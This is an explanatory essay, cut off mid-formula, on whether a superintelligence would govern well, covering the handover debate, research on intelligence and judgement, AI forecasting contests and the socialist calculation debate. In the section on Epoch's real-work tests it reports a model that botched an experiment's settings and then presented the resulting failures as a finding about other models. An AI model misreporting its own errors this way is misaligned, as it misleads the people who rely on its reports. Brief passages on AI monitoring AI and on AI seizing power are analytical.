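# Would a superintelligence govern well? Intelligence, decision-making and coordination

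## The claim that a superintelligence would govern well

A superintelligence is an AI system, or group of systems, that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Some people who build AI, and some who write about its dangers, expect or hope that one will eventually govern. The reasoning behind the hope is that a mind so much more capable than any minister's would make better decisions, so it would run a country well and end the failures of cooperation that people have never managed to fix, such as arms races and overfishing. Deliberately giving AI systems the final say over public decisions is usually called handover.

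### The terms

A pocket calculator beats everyone at arithmetic but is not a superintelligence, because it can do nothing else. A superintelligence would be more like a single adviser who reads a patient's scan better than the best radiologist and also finds a flaw in the patient's lease that a specialist lawyer missed. Governing is only partly a cognitive task. Drafting a law and forecasting its cost are cognitive tasks, but getting several million people to obey the law, or to tell the truth on a form, depends heavily on what those people do. The definition therefore doesn't settle whether a superintelligence would govern better than people, as it almost would if governing were purely cognitive.

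Judgement means choosing well under uncertainty, including which goals to weigh and when to revise a belief. Many people who are good at solving problems with a right answer still choose badly. When a family considers moving to another city for a better-paid job, working out the mortgage is a problem with a right answer. They need judgement to decide how much the salary should count against living near a grandmother and, if the move turns out to be a mistake, to admit it after six months.

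Effective government makes workable rules, carries them out, keeps its promises and corrects its mistakes. For example, a town council runs residents' parking effectively if the permits suit the street, wardens check them, the price stays where the council said it would, and drivers ticketed by mistake get their money back. Clever staff help with all of this, but they don't guarantee it. The economist James Broughel argues in *A Busier Government, Not a Better One* (2026) that AI could make government more capable without making it more effective, because today's agencies may use the extra capacity to produce better-looking justifications if their incentives don't change.

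The last two terms come from game theory, the mathematical study of choices that depend on other people's choices. If the front row at a concert stands up to see better, the row behind has to stand too, and soon the whole hall is standing, less comfortable and with the same view as before. This is a coordination failure, an outcome worse for everyone involved than another they could have reached together. It is also an equilibrium, a set of choices from which no one gains by changing only their own, because anyone who sits down alone can't see the stage. Equilibria can also be good, as when drivers in Britain each keep left because the others do. The concert is a problem for the view that intelligence would end coordination failures, because this kind of failure can happen even when everyone in the hall understands the situation.

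### Alexander's case, and the dispute over handover

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, made a much-discussed case for handover in *Against Against Handover* (October 2026). He treats the state as a provider of services and argues that an automated provider may turn out to be better. On this view, citizens can judge a government roughly as they judge an electricity company, by asking who does the job best.

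Alexander distinguishes handoverism from successionism, a harsher view that critics often conflate with it. As Parekh (2026) summarises the distinction in *AI*, a newsletter post on the controversy, successionism is the view that AI should replace humans as rulers of Earth even at the expense of human interests, and almost everyone in AI safety rejects it. Handoverism keeps human interests first and adds that aligned AIs, whose aims match what people want of them, may serve those interests best if they are in positions of control. Handoverism in Alexander's sense therefore rests partly on the expectation that such AIs would govern competently.

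An animation in Parekh's post moves a slider away from human control through five forms the handover could take: Kemalist AI, President Claude (after Anthropic's AI model), Parliament of Angels, Night Watchman and God. In political philosophy, a "night watchman" state keeps the peace and does little else, so the forms differ widely in how much the AI would govern. Alexander calls his fifth version "God", and Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, thinks Alexander prefers this version. In it, people build a godlike AI, satisfy themselves that it is fully aligned, and then tell it to arrange the world "as you see fit". Such a ruler would be a singleton, a single decision-maker at the top of the world order with no rival able to oppose it.

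Ruxandra Teslo, a scientist and writer who had just moved to San Francisco, wrote the reply that brought the word "handoverism" to a wider public. Her main objections concern consent and democracy, and so address an AI's right to rule more than its ability. Two others concern competence. She does not see how anyone could establish that the AI was benevolent, and she struggled to find a concrete account of how a handover would work. The most concrete she knows of is *AI 2040*, a proposal by prominent members of the AI safety community. According to Parekh, Teslo also estimates that 30 to 40 percent of the AI safety community outside AI companies holds some version of handoverism, as does a higher share of people in core roles inside them. These figures deserve little weight because they reflect one newcomer's impression from conversations.

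Many of those people do not seem to believe that an AI would govern especially well. An employee of a large AI company told Teslo that he did not prefer rule by AI, but that it was better than everyone dying and he could see no other option once superintelligence existed. Dean Ball, head of strategic futures at OpenAI, calls this mood a "silent consensus" in *The Silent Consensus* (2026), which he adapted from a lecture he gave at Harvard. The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) quotes him as saying, "It is consensus because people share the intuition that it is inevitable." Ball urged his audience to reject it. The belief that a handover is coming is not evidence that the resulting government would be good.

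The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz also opposes handover, but he is more pessimistic about the alternatives. In *Being Against Handoverism* (2026), he says that every other arrangement he has seen is either worse or too unstable to last, and that the only plan he knows of that avoids handover without being at least as doomed is not to build superintelligence. His example is Boaz Barak's proposal to keep people in control by using AI to monitor AI and by keeping aligned systems ahead of misaligned ones. Mowshowitz agrees with Barak that the present course leads to a quick loss of control, but points out that even Barak's better course needs a cap on the rate of progress, which Barak does not know how to set or enforce.

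In November the dispute reached the heads of the AI companies. *Scoop: AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will* (Axios, 2026) reported that many people at Anthropic think humans ought to give up "some decision-making power" to superintelligent AI. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Alexandr Wang of Meta had spoken in favor of keeping humans in charge, though neither named Anthropic. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called it absurd to suggest that he wants people to surrender their free will, and said that legitimate democratic processes must govern AI. Axios stood by its story. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Newsweek, 2026) reported that Amodei distinguishes between an AI that governs society and one that completes a task, such as driving a car.

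Not everyone believed Amodei's denial. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, thinks it is reasonable to infer from Amodei's own writing that he supports handover, and points to more explicit statements by other Anthropic leaders. Lovely (2026), in *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, objects that nobody voted for the project of replacing people with machines, and cites an old company slide that described Anthropic's vision as a "utopia ruled by god in a box". Zhou (2026), in *Spitting in the Face of Glaude*, dates the slide to 2023. Mowshowitz doubts that the slide had full corporate approval, and finds the denial consistent with Amodei's other public statements.

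Part of this argument is about what "some decision-making power" means. It is much weaker than the final say, and Mowshowitz remarks that his own AI coding session was exercising some as he wrote. A person can let software settle many small questions a day and still be able to overrule it. Handover begins when people lose either the ability or the authority to do so.

### Six premises

The dispute leaves the claim about competence largely unexamined. The argument from "far more intelligent" to "governs well" works only if something like the following is true.

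1. **Judgement.** Greater intelligence brings better judgement. The system weighs goals sensibly and changes its mind when it should, as well as solving the problems that people set it.
2. **Knowledge.** The ruler can obtain the knowledge it needs, including facts that people have reasons to hide and facts that nobody has yet written down.
3. **No further limit.** Once the ruler has judgement and knowledge, nothing else stands in the way: no question too hard for any computer, for example, and no conflict between aims that any ruler would have to leave partly unsatisfied.
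4. **Coordination.** Intelligent agents coordinate. If several superintelligences share power, as the name "Parliament of Angels" suggests, they reach agreements and keep them. A singleton has no equals to bargain with, but it still has to deal with people.
5. **Execution.** Officials, courts, machines and citizens carry out the decisions. Some writers hope that AI would cure bureaucracy at this point, while Farrell and Shalizi deny, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology*, that it promises a truly post-human bureaucracy.
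6. **Correction.** When the ruler gets something wrong, someone notices and the government puts it right.

Together the six premises would make a strong case. Not all of them are necessary, since a government can survive much poor execution, and a very able ruler might make up for a weakness in one area with strength in another. But an advocate who drops a premise needs to explain what takes its place.

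The whole chain also assumes that the system wants the people it governs to do well and does not secretly pursue some other end. Many writers on AI risk deny that anyone can count on this, and Alexander makes it an explicit condition of his fifth version. Granting it isolates the question of competence, because a malevolent superintelligence could pass every test of ability and still govern disastrously. But a ruler with good intentions still has to choose between goals, and two well-meaning people can disagree about whether a town needs a hospital more than a railway.

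### Would, probably would, or would do better than people

"A superintelligence would govern well" can mean that it necessarily would, that it probably would, or that it would govern better than people do. The evidence needed to refute the claim differs greatly between these readings.

The necessary version of the claim is that no well-meaning superintelligence could govern badly, so one coherent counterexample refutes it. Suppose the system takes office and the entire civil service goes on strike. Its orders are excellent, but nobody carries them out. An advocate may answer that a superintelligence would have foreseen the strike and bought off the strikers. Perhaps it usually would, but the necessary version requires that it could never fail to. The only way to rescue that version is to say that any system that failed to prevent the strike was not a superintelligence, which makes the claim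 true by definition and useless as a guide to anything.

The claim that a superintelligence would probably govern well can survive an occasional exception. To refute it, a critic has to show that some premise fails under the ordinary conditions of government, or that enough of the premises are doubtful at once. Having six premises helps the critic, because each can be likely while the chance that all of them hold is close to even. If each had a 90 percent chance of holding, independently of the rest, all six would hold with probability 0.9⁶, or about 53 percent. For all six to hold with 90 percent probability, each would need a probability of about 98 percent. These figures probably understate the chance that a superintelligence would govern well. The premises are unlikely to be independent, since a ruler with excellent judgement should also be better at finding things out and at spotting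 its own errors, and the government might do tolerably well even if one premise were false.

The comparative version of the claim, that a superintelligence would govern better than people do, is the hardest to refute. Alexander's picture of the state as a service provider depends on this version, because customers switch to a better service even if it is imperfect. Listing blunders that a superintelligence might commit does not refute it, since human governments blunder constantly. A critic has to show that people would generally decide as well or better, or that the machine's mistakes, though rarer, would be so much worse that they would outweigh its successes.

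Whether a superintelligence would govern better than people depends on which people it is compared with. A well-run democracy is harder to improve on than a corrupt dictatorship. The hardest to improve on is a human government that consults the same superintelligence and keeps the final say. It would have access to much of the same analysis, so handover could improve on it only where the human veto does harm, for example by causing delay or letting ministers ignore good advice. Those harms may be large, but an advocate of handover has to show that they are, and showing that the superintelligence is more intelligent than ministers is not enough. The comparison with a service provider is also weak in the "God" version, where a dissatisfied customer has no rival company to go to.

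### Where intelligence is the limiting factor

Amodei's 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, written two years before the dispute, offers a useful way to test the premises. Economists ask how much one more unit of labour or land would add to output if everything else stayed the same, and Amodei proposed asking the same about intelligence. In his example, an air force needs both planes and pilots, and extra pilots do little if it has run out of planes. The marginal returns to intelligence in a task are how much a bit more intelligence would add to the result, and they are high only where intelligence is the limiting factor, the thing in shortest supply.

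His essay lists other things that can limit progress. Experiments on cells and animals can't be hurried. Data may be missing. Some systems are chaotic, so even a very powerful AI could predict them only slightly further ahead than people can now. Laws, habits and unwilling people get in the way, and physics sets limits that no one can get around. Amodei still expects intelligence to find ways around many of these obstacles over time, for instance by designing better experiments. In biology, he thought AI might compress fifty to a hundred years of progress into five to ten, which would be an enormous gain but far from an instant one.

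Intelligence would also help with some public problems more than others. A tax office that cannot spot fraud in millions of returns lacks something very like intelligence, and a superintelligence would probably help it a great deal. Two towns that quarrel over a river may both understand the hydrology but have no reason to trust each other's promises to take less water. A better hydrologist would help them little, although a ruler that found a way to make those promises enforceable would help a lot. Amodei saw no strong reason to think that AI would inherently advance democracy and peace in the way he thought it would advance health.

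## Whether greater intelligence brings better judgement

By definition, a superintelligence outdoes people at nearly all cognitive tasks, but weighing goals and revising beliefs could be among the exceptions. The first premise, that greater intelligence brings better judgement, therefore needs testing, and the only minds available to test are people and present-day AI systems.

### Intelligence and rationality in people

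The psychologist Keith Stanovich argues that intelligence and rationality are different. Intelligence, in the sense that IQ tests measure, is roughly the mental power a person can bring to a problem. Rationality, for Stanovich, means having appropriate goals, acting sensibly on them, and holding beliefs that fit the evidence, which is close to judgement. A doctor may be able to work out that a positive test for a very rare disease is probably a false alarm, but still frighten the patient because the doctor never thinks to do the calculation. Psychologists call this mistake base-rate neglect. The British Psychological Society's *What intelligence tests miss* lists it among several classic errors that have little to do with intelligence in university samples, provided each participant sees only one version of the problem and so gets no hint about what the experiment is testing.

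Stanovich, Richard West and Maggie Toplak found much the same for myside bias, the habit of weighing evidence in favour of what one already thinks. In one experiment, a group of Americans read that a German car was eight times as likely as a typical family car to kill the people in the other car in a crash. About 78 percent wanted the United States to ban it. A second group read the same statistic about the Ford Explorer, the American car it actually described, and only 51 percent thought Germany should ban it. Some of the gap may reflect loyalty rather than faulty reasoning, but it was just as large among participants above the median in intelligence as among those below. The researchers also examined 15 other biased beliefs, such as smokers playing down the harm of second-hand smoke, and the more able group was no less biased on any of them. Most participants in this research were university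 students, so it provides little evidence about people of low ability.

Intelligence does help people keep their beliefs from affecting how they judge an argument's logic, if they are warned to do so. One example is the argument that all things that are smoked are good for the health, cigarettes are smoked, and therefore cigarettes are good for the health. The conclusion is absurd, but it follows from the premises. When participants are told to ignore what they know about smoking and judge only the logic, the more intelligent ones do better. Stanovich and colleagues conclude that intelligence gives people the ability to set a belief aside, but doesn't reliably help them recognise when they need to.

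That is fairly good news for an AI ruler, because its designers could give it a standing instruction to set its earlier opinions aside, and fatigue wouldn't make it forget. But they would still need to know which opinions were distorting its judgement, so they couldn't warn it about a bias that nobody had noticed.

### Motivated numeracy

A well-known experiment suggests that ability can even make bias worse. Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017), in *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government*, measured the numeracy of 1,111 American adults, meaning their ability and inclination to reason with numbers, and showed each of them one small table. For some, it gave the results of a trial of a skin cream:

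| | Rash got better | Rash got worse |
|---|---|---|
| Used the cream | 223 | 75 |
| Did not use it | 107 | 21 |

About 75 percent of the people who used the cream got better (223 of 298), compared with about 84 percent of those who didn't (107 of 128), so the data suggest that the cream makes the rash worse. Some 59 percent of participants got this problem wrong, and the most numerate did best. The wrong answer is tempting because 223 is by far the largest number. Other participants saw the same four numbers as results from cities that had or had not banned people from carrying concealed handguns in public, and had to say whether the ban went with more crime or less. The researchers swapped the column headings for half of the participants, so that the correct answer favoured the cream or the ban in only some versions of the problem.

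Kahan and colleagues found that polarization over the handgun evidence rose with numeracy, the opposite of what we would expect if people disagreed because they misunderstood the evidence. Less numerate partisans were about 25 percentage points more likely to reach the correct answer when it suited their politics than when it didn't, and among highly numerate partisans the difference was about 45 points. One explanation is that nearly everyone first sees a tempting but wrong answer. People who like that answer stop there, and among those who dislike it, only the numerate can work out why it is wrong.

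Later studies cast doubt on the claim that skill with numbers makes political bias worse. In *Motivated Numeracy and Active Reasoning* (2019), Connor, Sullivan and colleagues ran a version of the experiment with 746 Western Europeans, using immigration in place of guns. People again misread data that went against their politics, but the highly numerate were no more polarized than anyone else. A larger American-style test, *A preregistered replication of motivated numeracy* (2021), for which the researchers fixed their analysis in advance, also failed to reproduce the original pattern. Still, skill with numbers doesn't seem to cure the bias, and that is enough to count against the first premise.

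### Intelligence and forecasting

The evidence for the premise is better in forecasting. Between 2011 and 2015, a research agency of the US intelligence services ran tournaments in which thousands of volunteers put probabilities on world events, such as whether a president would lose office by a certain date. Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers led the winning team, the Good Judgment Project. The organisers graded forecasts with the Brier score, which in its simplest form is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Someone who gives an event an 80 percent chance scores (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04 if it happens and (0 − 0.8)² = 0.64 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and misplaced confidence raises a score sharply.

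In *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (2015), Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues analysed two years of forecasts by 743 of these volunteers on 199 events. Fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar puzzles, had a correlation of a little over 0.2 with accuracy, which accounts for only about 5 percent of the differences in accuracy between forecasters. How often people updated their forecasts was a much better predictor, with a correlation of about 0.5. The best forecasters, whom Tetlock called superforecasters, outscored roughly 80 percent of the population on tests of intelligence and knowledge, but a great many people who are just as intelligent can't forecast nearly as well.

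These results are compatible with the work on myside bias. Forecasters in a tournament know they will be scored only on accuracy, which constantly reminds them to put their wishes aside. A minister defending a favourite policy has no such reminder and may be out of office before the results come in. Intelligence therefore probably helps more in the tournament. But frequent updating was also strongly linked to accuracy, which suggests that a good part of judgement is the diligence to return to a question every week and revise the forecast, something a machine can do easily.

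### Clever and educated leaders

Governing differs from forecasting, so studies of people who have held office should be more informative. But few politicians take IQ tests, so researchers have mostly had to use education as a proxy for intelligence.

*Do Educated Leaders Matter?* (Timothy Besley, Jose Montalvo and Marta Reynal-Querol, 2011) uses data on more than 1,000 national leaders between 1875 and 2004 to test whether leaders' education affects economic growth. Because prosperous countries may simply choose more educated leaders, the paper focuses on leaders who left office through natural death or illness, since the timing of such departures has little to do with the economy. Growth suffered more when the departing leader was highly educated, which suggests that those leaders had been helping growth.

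Nicholas Carnes and Noam Lupu came to the opposite conclusion in *What Good Is a College Degree?* (2016). They re-examined national leaders and also studied members of the US Congress and Brazilian mayors, whose accounts federal auditors inspect at random. Politicians with degrees did not bring faster growth, pass more bills or prove less corrupt. The wider range of outcomes counts in favour of their study. The dispute over national growth is harder to settle, because few leaders die in office and a handful of unusual cases can change the result. A degree is also a poor measure of intelligence, because in many of these countries, for much of the period, it mainly showed that a person's parents had money.

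John Antonakis, Robert House and Dean Simonton studied intelligence and leadership in *Can Super Smart Leaders Suffer From Too Much of a Good Thing?* (2017). They tested the intelligence of 379 mid-level managers in private companies and asked the people around the managers to rate how they led. Ratings rose with intelligence up to an IQ of about 120 and then fell. Simonton had predicted this pattern decades earlier because he thought followers would struggle to understand and identify with a leader much more intelligent than they were. The study measured how good the managers' leadership seemed to others, not the quality of their decisions. But the two can't be separated completely in a government that depends on persuading people.

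### Why the human evidence doesn't stretch far

Selection effects distort all these studies of leaders. Suppose a party only picks candidates who are very clever or very charming. Its less clever politicians will then tend to be the charming ones. If both qualities help a person govern, the less clever politicians will do about as well as the others, and a researcher who studies only politicians may wrongly conclude that cleverness doesn't help.

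A narrow range has a similar effect even without charm. If intelligence has a correlation of *r* with performance among people in general, and office-holders vary in intelligence only *u* times as much as people in general do, the correlation among office-holders is about

*r′* = *ru* / √(1 − *r*² + *r*²*u*²)

With *r* = 0.5 and *u* = 0.5, *r′* is about 0.28. A substantial benefit in the whole population would look weak among politicians, and a small study could easily miss it. The university samples in the work on myside bias have the same problem, but it doesn't explain why some of the correlations there were zero, because a narrow range shrinks a correlation without reducing it to zero.

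So the true effect of intelligence on people's judgement may be larger than these studies show, but that is far from establishing what would happen well above the human range. An IQ score only ranks a person against other people, so it gives no scale for extending the managers' curve from 120 to a superintelligence. The downturn might get much worse as the gap between leader and followers grows, or it might vanish if the leader can explain its decisions well enough to much less intelligent followers. People of every IQ have roughly the same kind of brain and the same need to stay on good terms with their own side. A machine may lack that need, or may have picked it up from the human writing it learned from. This uncertainty weakens the sceptics' case as much as the optimists', because clever people with bad judgement don't show that a superintelligence would have bad judgement too.

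### AI forecasters against the best people

Present AI systems are a closer comparison, and researchers have compared their judgement with people's most carefully in forecasting. Metaculus, a website where people compete to predict events, runs tournaments between AI bots and ten of its professional forecasters. In the spring 2026 round, both sides answered 99 of the same questions, such as how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in a quarter. The organisers hid the professionals' answers so that the bots couldn't copy them. They combined the ten best bots into one team and the professionals into another. A score of zero means the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the professionals won.

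| Round | Bot team's score against the professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that the professionals' latest lead over the bots is far too small to distinguish from luck. Four of the ten professionals still beat every bot, down from nine in the spring. The bots had shown no clear progress through 2024 and the first half of 2025, so extrapolating from those rounds would have badly underestimated their performance in 2026.

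A second contest produced a similar result by a weaker method. ForecastBench continually compares AI systems with superforecasters, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported in July 2026 that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from them. The best system ranked above the superforecasters' median on questions from prediction markets, where people bet on events. These questions often require judgement about one-off events, while many of the test's other questions are about where a data series will go next.

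The company Good Judgment, which grew out of Tetlock and Mellers's project and sells human forecasts, disputes this. Its *Not So Fast* points out that the superforecasters made their predictions in 2024, mostly working alone and with little chance to update, and that the Institute has had to extrapolate from those predictions ever since. The company also suspects that the machines are copying market prices. An earlier model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it had seen. When the Financial Times tested an AI system on US interest-rate decisions, the system matched the market but didn't beat it, and its explanations showed that it had relied heavily on market prices. Good Judgment has an obvious interest in the matter, but its complaint about the 2024 baseline is fair, and the Institute itself lists it as a caveat. That complaint doesn't apply to the Metaculus results,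 where people answered the same questions in the same months as the machines.

In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, De Neufville (2026) offers an explanation of how the gap closed. He is a forecaster who now works with an AI forecasting company, and a year earlier he had written that language models couldn't compete with the best people. He still thinks their judgement is generally worse than a person's, because they lack the feel for how things usually go that people get from experience. But he now thinks this matters less, because people fall back on judgement when a proper analysis would take too long, and an AI can do in half an hour the research that would take him a week. For one question, the company's system read election results in Amharic from the Ethiopian election board's documents. If he is right, a superintelligence could make decisions as good as a wise person's without being wise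 in the same way, at least where there are documents to read.

Governments, however, mostly need conditional forecasts, such as whether unemployment will rise if they cut a tax, compared with what will happen if they don't. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, accepts that AI equals or beats top humans on traditional questions and lists conditional forecasts first among the remaining challenges. They are harder to grade because the government either cuts the tax or doesn't, and nobody sees the other outcome. The Metaculus questions also resolve within months, whereas a pension reform may take thirty years to go wrong.

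### Work without an answer key

AI's results are less impressive outside forecasting. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in the field, has been grading models on tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics and planning research projects, by the standards it applies to its staff. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes the October round, in which the two best models met 65 percent of those standards on average. They did better at clearly defined tasks like coding and data analysis than at open-ended ones. One model, asked to run a pilot experiment on other models, set the output limit too low for them to finish their answers, so 22 percent of the runs returned nothing. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities. A benefits office that made the same kind of mistake would lose applications and treat the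 drop as evidence that poverty had fallen.

Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six models in the November round met the employee standard on any task. The two leading models roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark results, but Anthropic's Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher than OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra on the real work. This resembles Stanovich's finding about people, since the two models had similar test scores but differed a good deal in how well they used their ability. It is weak evidence, though, because it compares only one pair of models on one organisation's tasks. The models also reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts, and showed what looks a lot like myside bias by preferring their own output to better work by people.

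Some of these shortcomings are shrinking quickly. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 percent in November, which puts Fable 5.2 at about 82 percent. That is well above the previous month's best score, if the two rounds were comparable. Epoch had already dropped one task, making a basic chart, because a model could do it acceptably most of the time. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) finds that the remaining gaps no longer come from simple errors or hallucinations (confident inventions), and that they are harder to describe than the old ones.

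Gaps seem to close fastest where someone can check the answer. The researchers Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan also see a growing divide between checkable and open-ended tasks. This is probably because developers can automatically reward a model for code that runs, but can't so easily reward it for choosing the right question. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) report that Epoch gave AI agents thousands of dollars' worth of computing time and asked them to discover a new training method as good as one that human researchers had recently found. The agents' best efforts achieved 15 percent of that method's gains.

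*Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (Evans, 2026) reports a related weakness. In the study, 6,749 scientists rated research ideas that AI models had generated from the scientists' own papers. No model proposed a null hypothesis (that one thing has no effect on another) unprompted, though people do so more freely. This would be a serious fault in a ruler, because the correct forecast for a new programme is often that it will achieve nothing. The models also did worst in fields where experts hold competing theories and context matters, as is true of most public policy.

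The same study gives some reason to think this problem can be fixed. AI systems that rated the ideas agreed only weakly with the experts, but a fairly small model that the researchers trained on the experts' ratings did up to 27 percent better than the leading systems and was about as consistent as human peer reviewers. A machine can therefore learn taste from people who have it, but nobody could teach it judgement better than any person's in this way. Its developers would have to find some other signal, perhaps the eventual results of decisions, and in government those come late and are hard to separate from the effects of other events.

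### Whether errors become more coherent

If a superintelligence still made mistakes, it would matter what kind they were. Suppose that a region needs 100 new hospital beds, and a government asks the same AI system for the number many times. If the answer is always 80, the system has a bias, a consistent error in one direction. If half the answers are 80 and half are 120, they are right on average but the government can't rely on any one of them, and this scatter is called variance. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, separated the two in the errors of AI models, using the relation

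error = bias² + variance

Incoherence here means the share of the error that comes from variance. If the correct answer is 100, and half the answers given are 80 and half are 100, the average answer is 90. The bias is 10, which gives a squared bias of 100. Each answer is 10 away from the average, so the variance is also 100. The total error is the sum of the two, 200, so incoherence is 100/200, or one half.

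The researchers gave models programming tasks and questions about science, general knowledge and AI safety, usually at least 30 times each. The longer a model reasoned or the more actions it took, the more of its error came from variance. This was partly because hard questions take longer. But across repeated attempts at the same question, a model's errors were also more scattered when it reasoned for longer than usual, though it was about as accurate.

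In Qwen3, a family of models of different sizes, bigger models made fewer errors on both easy and hard questions. Their remaining errors became more consistent on easy questions. On the hardest questions, variance made up a growing share of the error, though Hägele and colleagues call that trend noisy. They saw a similar pattern when they trained small models to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As these models grew, their bias fell much faster than their variance, which suggests that they learned the right goal sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably.

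Incoherence is a share of the error, so a model can become more incoherent while making fewer mistakes of every kind, and the number of mistakes matters more to a hospital planner. The models are also old by now. The largest Qwen3 model in the study had 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and the others were 2025 models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Still, the finding is evidence against the idea that growing capability automatically makes a system steady and single-minded on the hardest problems, which are the ones a government would most want to hand over.

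Variance is also easy to reduce by averaging. Hägele and colleagues averaged several attempts by one model, and the variance fell in proportion to the number of attempts, so that ten attempts left about a tenth of it. A government could have its AI draft a budget fifty times and compare the drafts, which no finance minister can do. However, averaging did not reduce bias, and it can't be used on a decision that is already being carried out, such as demolishing a neighbourhood, because the action can't be repeated. The result also depends on whose answers are averaged. In the summer Metaculus tournament, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08 against the professionals, far worse than the best ten.

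For a ruler, the more worrying errors are consistent ones that come from the goal itself. Hägele and colleagues note that their tasks had clear right answers, and they worry that where developers specify the goal badly, the resulting bias would dominate as other errors shrink. A more capable system would then pursue the wrong goal more accurately. Public goals are nearly always badly specified. For example, a government that tells its AI to cut hospital waiting times may get shorter waits because fewer patients can join the list. Even a well-intentioned system would need to notice that nobody wanted this, and success on questions with known answers is poor evidence that it would.

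### Cleverness and power

Another objection is that even good judgement isn't mainly what makes rulers effective. In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, Patel (2026), who hosts a podcast on AI, recalls defining intelligence as the ability to achieve one's goals across a wide range of domains. Someone replied that by this definition Donald Trump must be the most intelligent person in the world, with Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin close behind. Patel concluded that he had defined power instead. If intelligence means something more like skill with abstract concepts, the most powerful people clearly don't have the most of it. Patel thinks power comes mostly from the authority and trust needed to get many people to work together. Trump, for example, is powerful because hundreds of millions of people regard the American government as legitimate.

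His example from the other direction is Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine and died poor. Britain as a whole gained enormously from having many people like Trevithick, and Patel expects AI to win influence in the same way, through automated firms that outcompete others, more than through one system that outthinks everybody. (Whether more intelligent groups also cooperate better is a separate matter, with experiments of its own.)

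A reply posted beneath Patel's essay argues that he relies too much on how abilities happen to be distributed among people. A brilliant physicist may be hopeless with voters, but a single AI could combine the physicist's understanding with a politician's feel for people, and thousands of copies of it could work together. This is a good answer to the claim that intelligence and political skill can't go together. It is less convincing about trust, because trust depends on other people. Even if a newcomer to a village is the cleverest and most likeable person there, the neighbours will still want to know them for a few years before lending them money.

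Patel's argument is weaker for a superintelligence that is handed control of government than for one that tries to seize power by being clever. The handover would give it legal authority, just as an election gives legal authority to a president of ordinary intelligence. But people wouldn't necessarily trust it. Even if it were right that a town should evacuate before a flood, and explained why better than any mayor could, some people would stay in their houses because they didn't believe it.

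## The knowledge a government needs

To evacuate a town before a flood, a ruler has to know how high the water will rise, but also which residents can't drive and who has a cousin with a minibus. The second premise is that a superintelligence could obtain facts like these. Economists argued over a similar premise for much of the twentieth century, when they asked whether a planning office could run a whole economy.

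### The socialist calculation debate

In 1920 the Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises argued that a socialist state could not use its resources sensibly, however able its officials. Suppose a railway can go through a mountain or around it. The tunnel needs more steel and engineers, and the detour needs more land and fuel. A private builder adds up the prices and picks the cheaper route. But if the state owns all the steelworks and land, nobody buys or sells them, so they have no market prices and the planners have no common unit for comparing the routes. Mises thought that no individual could do without such prices, "be he the greatest genius ever born" (quoted in Davidson 2024, *The economic institutions of artificial intelligence*).

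The Polish economist Oskar Lange replied in 1936 that a planning board could find the prices by trial and error, even if no steelworks were privately owned. The board announces a price for steel and tells factory managers to treat it as fixed, use the cheapest method of production, and expand until one more unit would cost more to make than it sells for. If factories then order 120 tonnes and the steelworks offer 100, the board raises the price. It lowers the price if unsold steel piles up. After enough rounds, supply roughly matches demand.

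Friedrich Hayek thought Lange had assumed away the hard part. In his 1945 essay *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, he argued that the facts an economy runs on are scattered among millions of people, and no one person ever has them all. Many are local and short-lived, such as a shipper's knowledge that a lorry will come back half empty on Thursday. People also can't put all their knowledge into words. A foreman may hear that a machine is about to fail without being able to describe the sound. Prices let other people benefit from this knowledge without learning it. If a tin mine closes, the price of tin rises, and a canning factory uses less tin even if its owner never hears about the mine. Hayek had also complained that a planning board would adjust prices too slowly and for overly broad categories of goods.

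A planner can fail for three reasons, which people often confuse. It may have all the facts but be unable to work out the best plan in time. It may be unable to collect facts that people already have. Or the facts may not exist yet. For example, not even the people in a town can say whether they will like a new kind of bread until a baker tries to sell it.

### Computing the plan

The Soviet mathematician Leonid Kantorovich gave planners their best tool, linear programming, which finds the most valuable mix of products that the available resources allow. A workshop might have 100 metres of cloth and 80 hours of machine time. A towel takes two metres and one hour, and a nappy takes one metre and one hour. If the planners value a towel at 3 and a nappy at 2, the best plan is 20 towels and 60 nappies, worth 180. With one more metre of cloth, the workshop could make 21 towels and 59 nappies,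 worth 181, so the extra metre is worth 1, which economists call its shadow price. Shadow prices meet part of Mises's challenge, because they value cloth and machine time in a common unit without anyone trading them, but somebody still has to decide how much towels and nappies are worth.

Kantorovich hoped to apply the method to the entire Soviet economy, as *Programming the USSR*, a history of his career, recounts. The statistician Cosma Shalizi (2012), in *In Soviet Union, Optimization Problem Solves You*, worked out how much computing that would take. With *n* quantities to decide, *m* constraints, and a permitted error of ε, the best guarantee he had for the number of arithmetic steps was proportional to

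(*m* + *n*)^1.5 × *n*² × log(1/ε)

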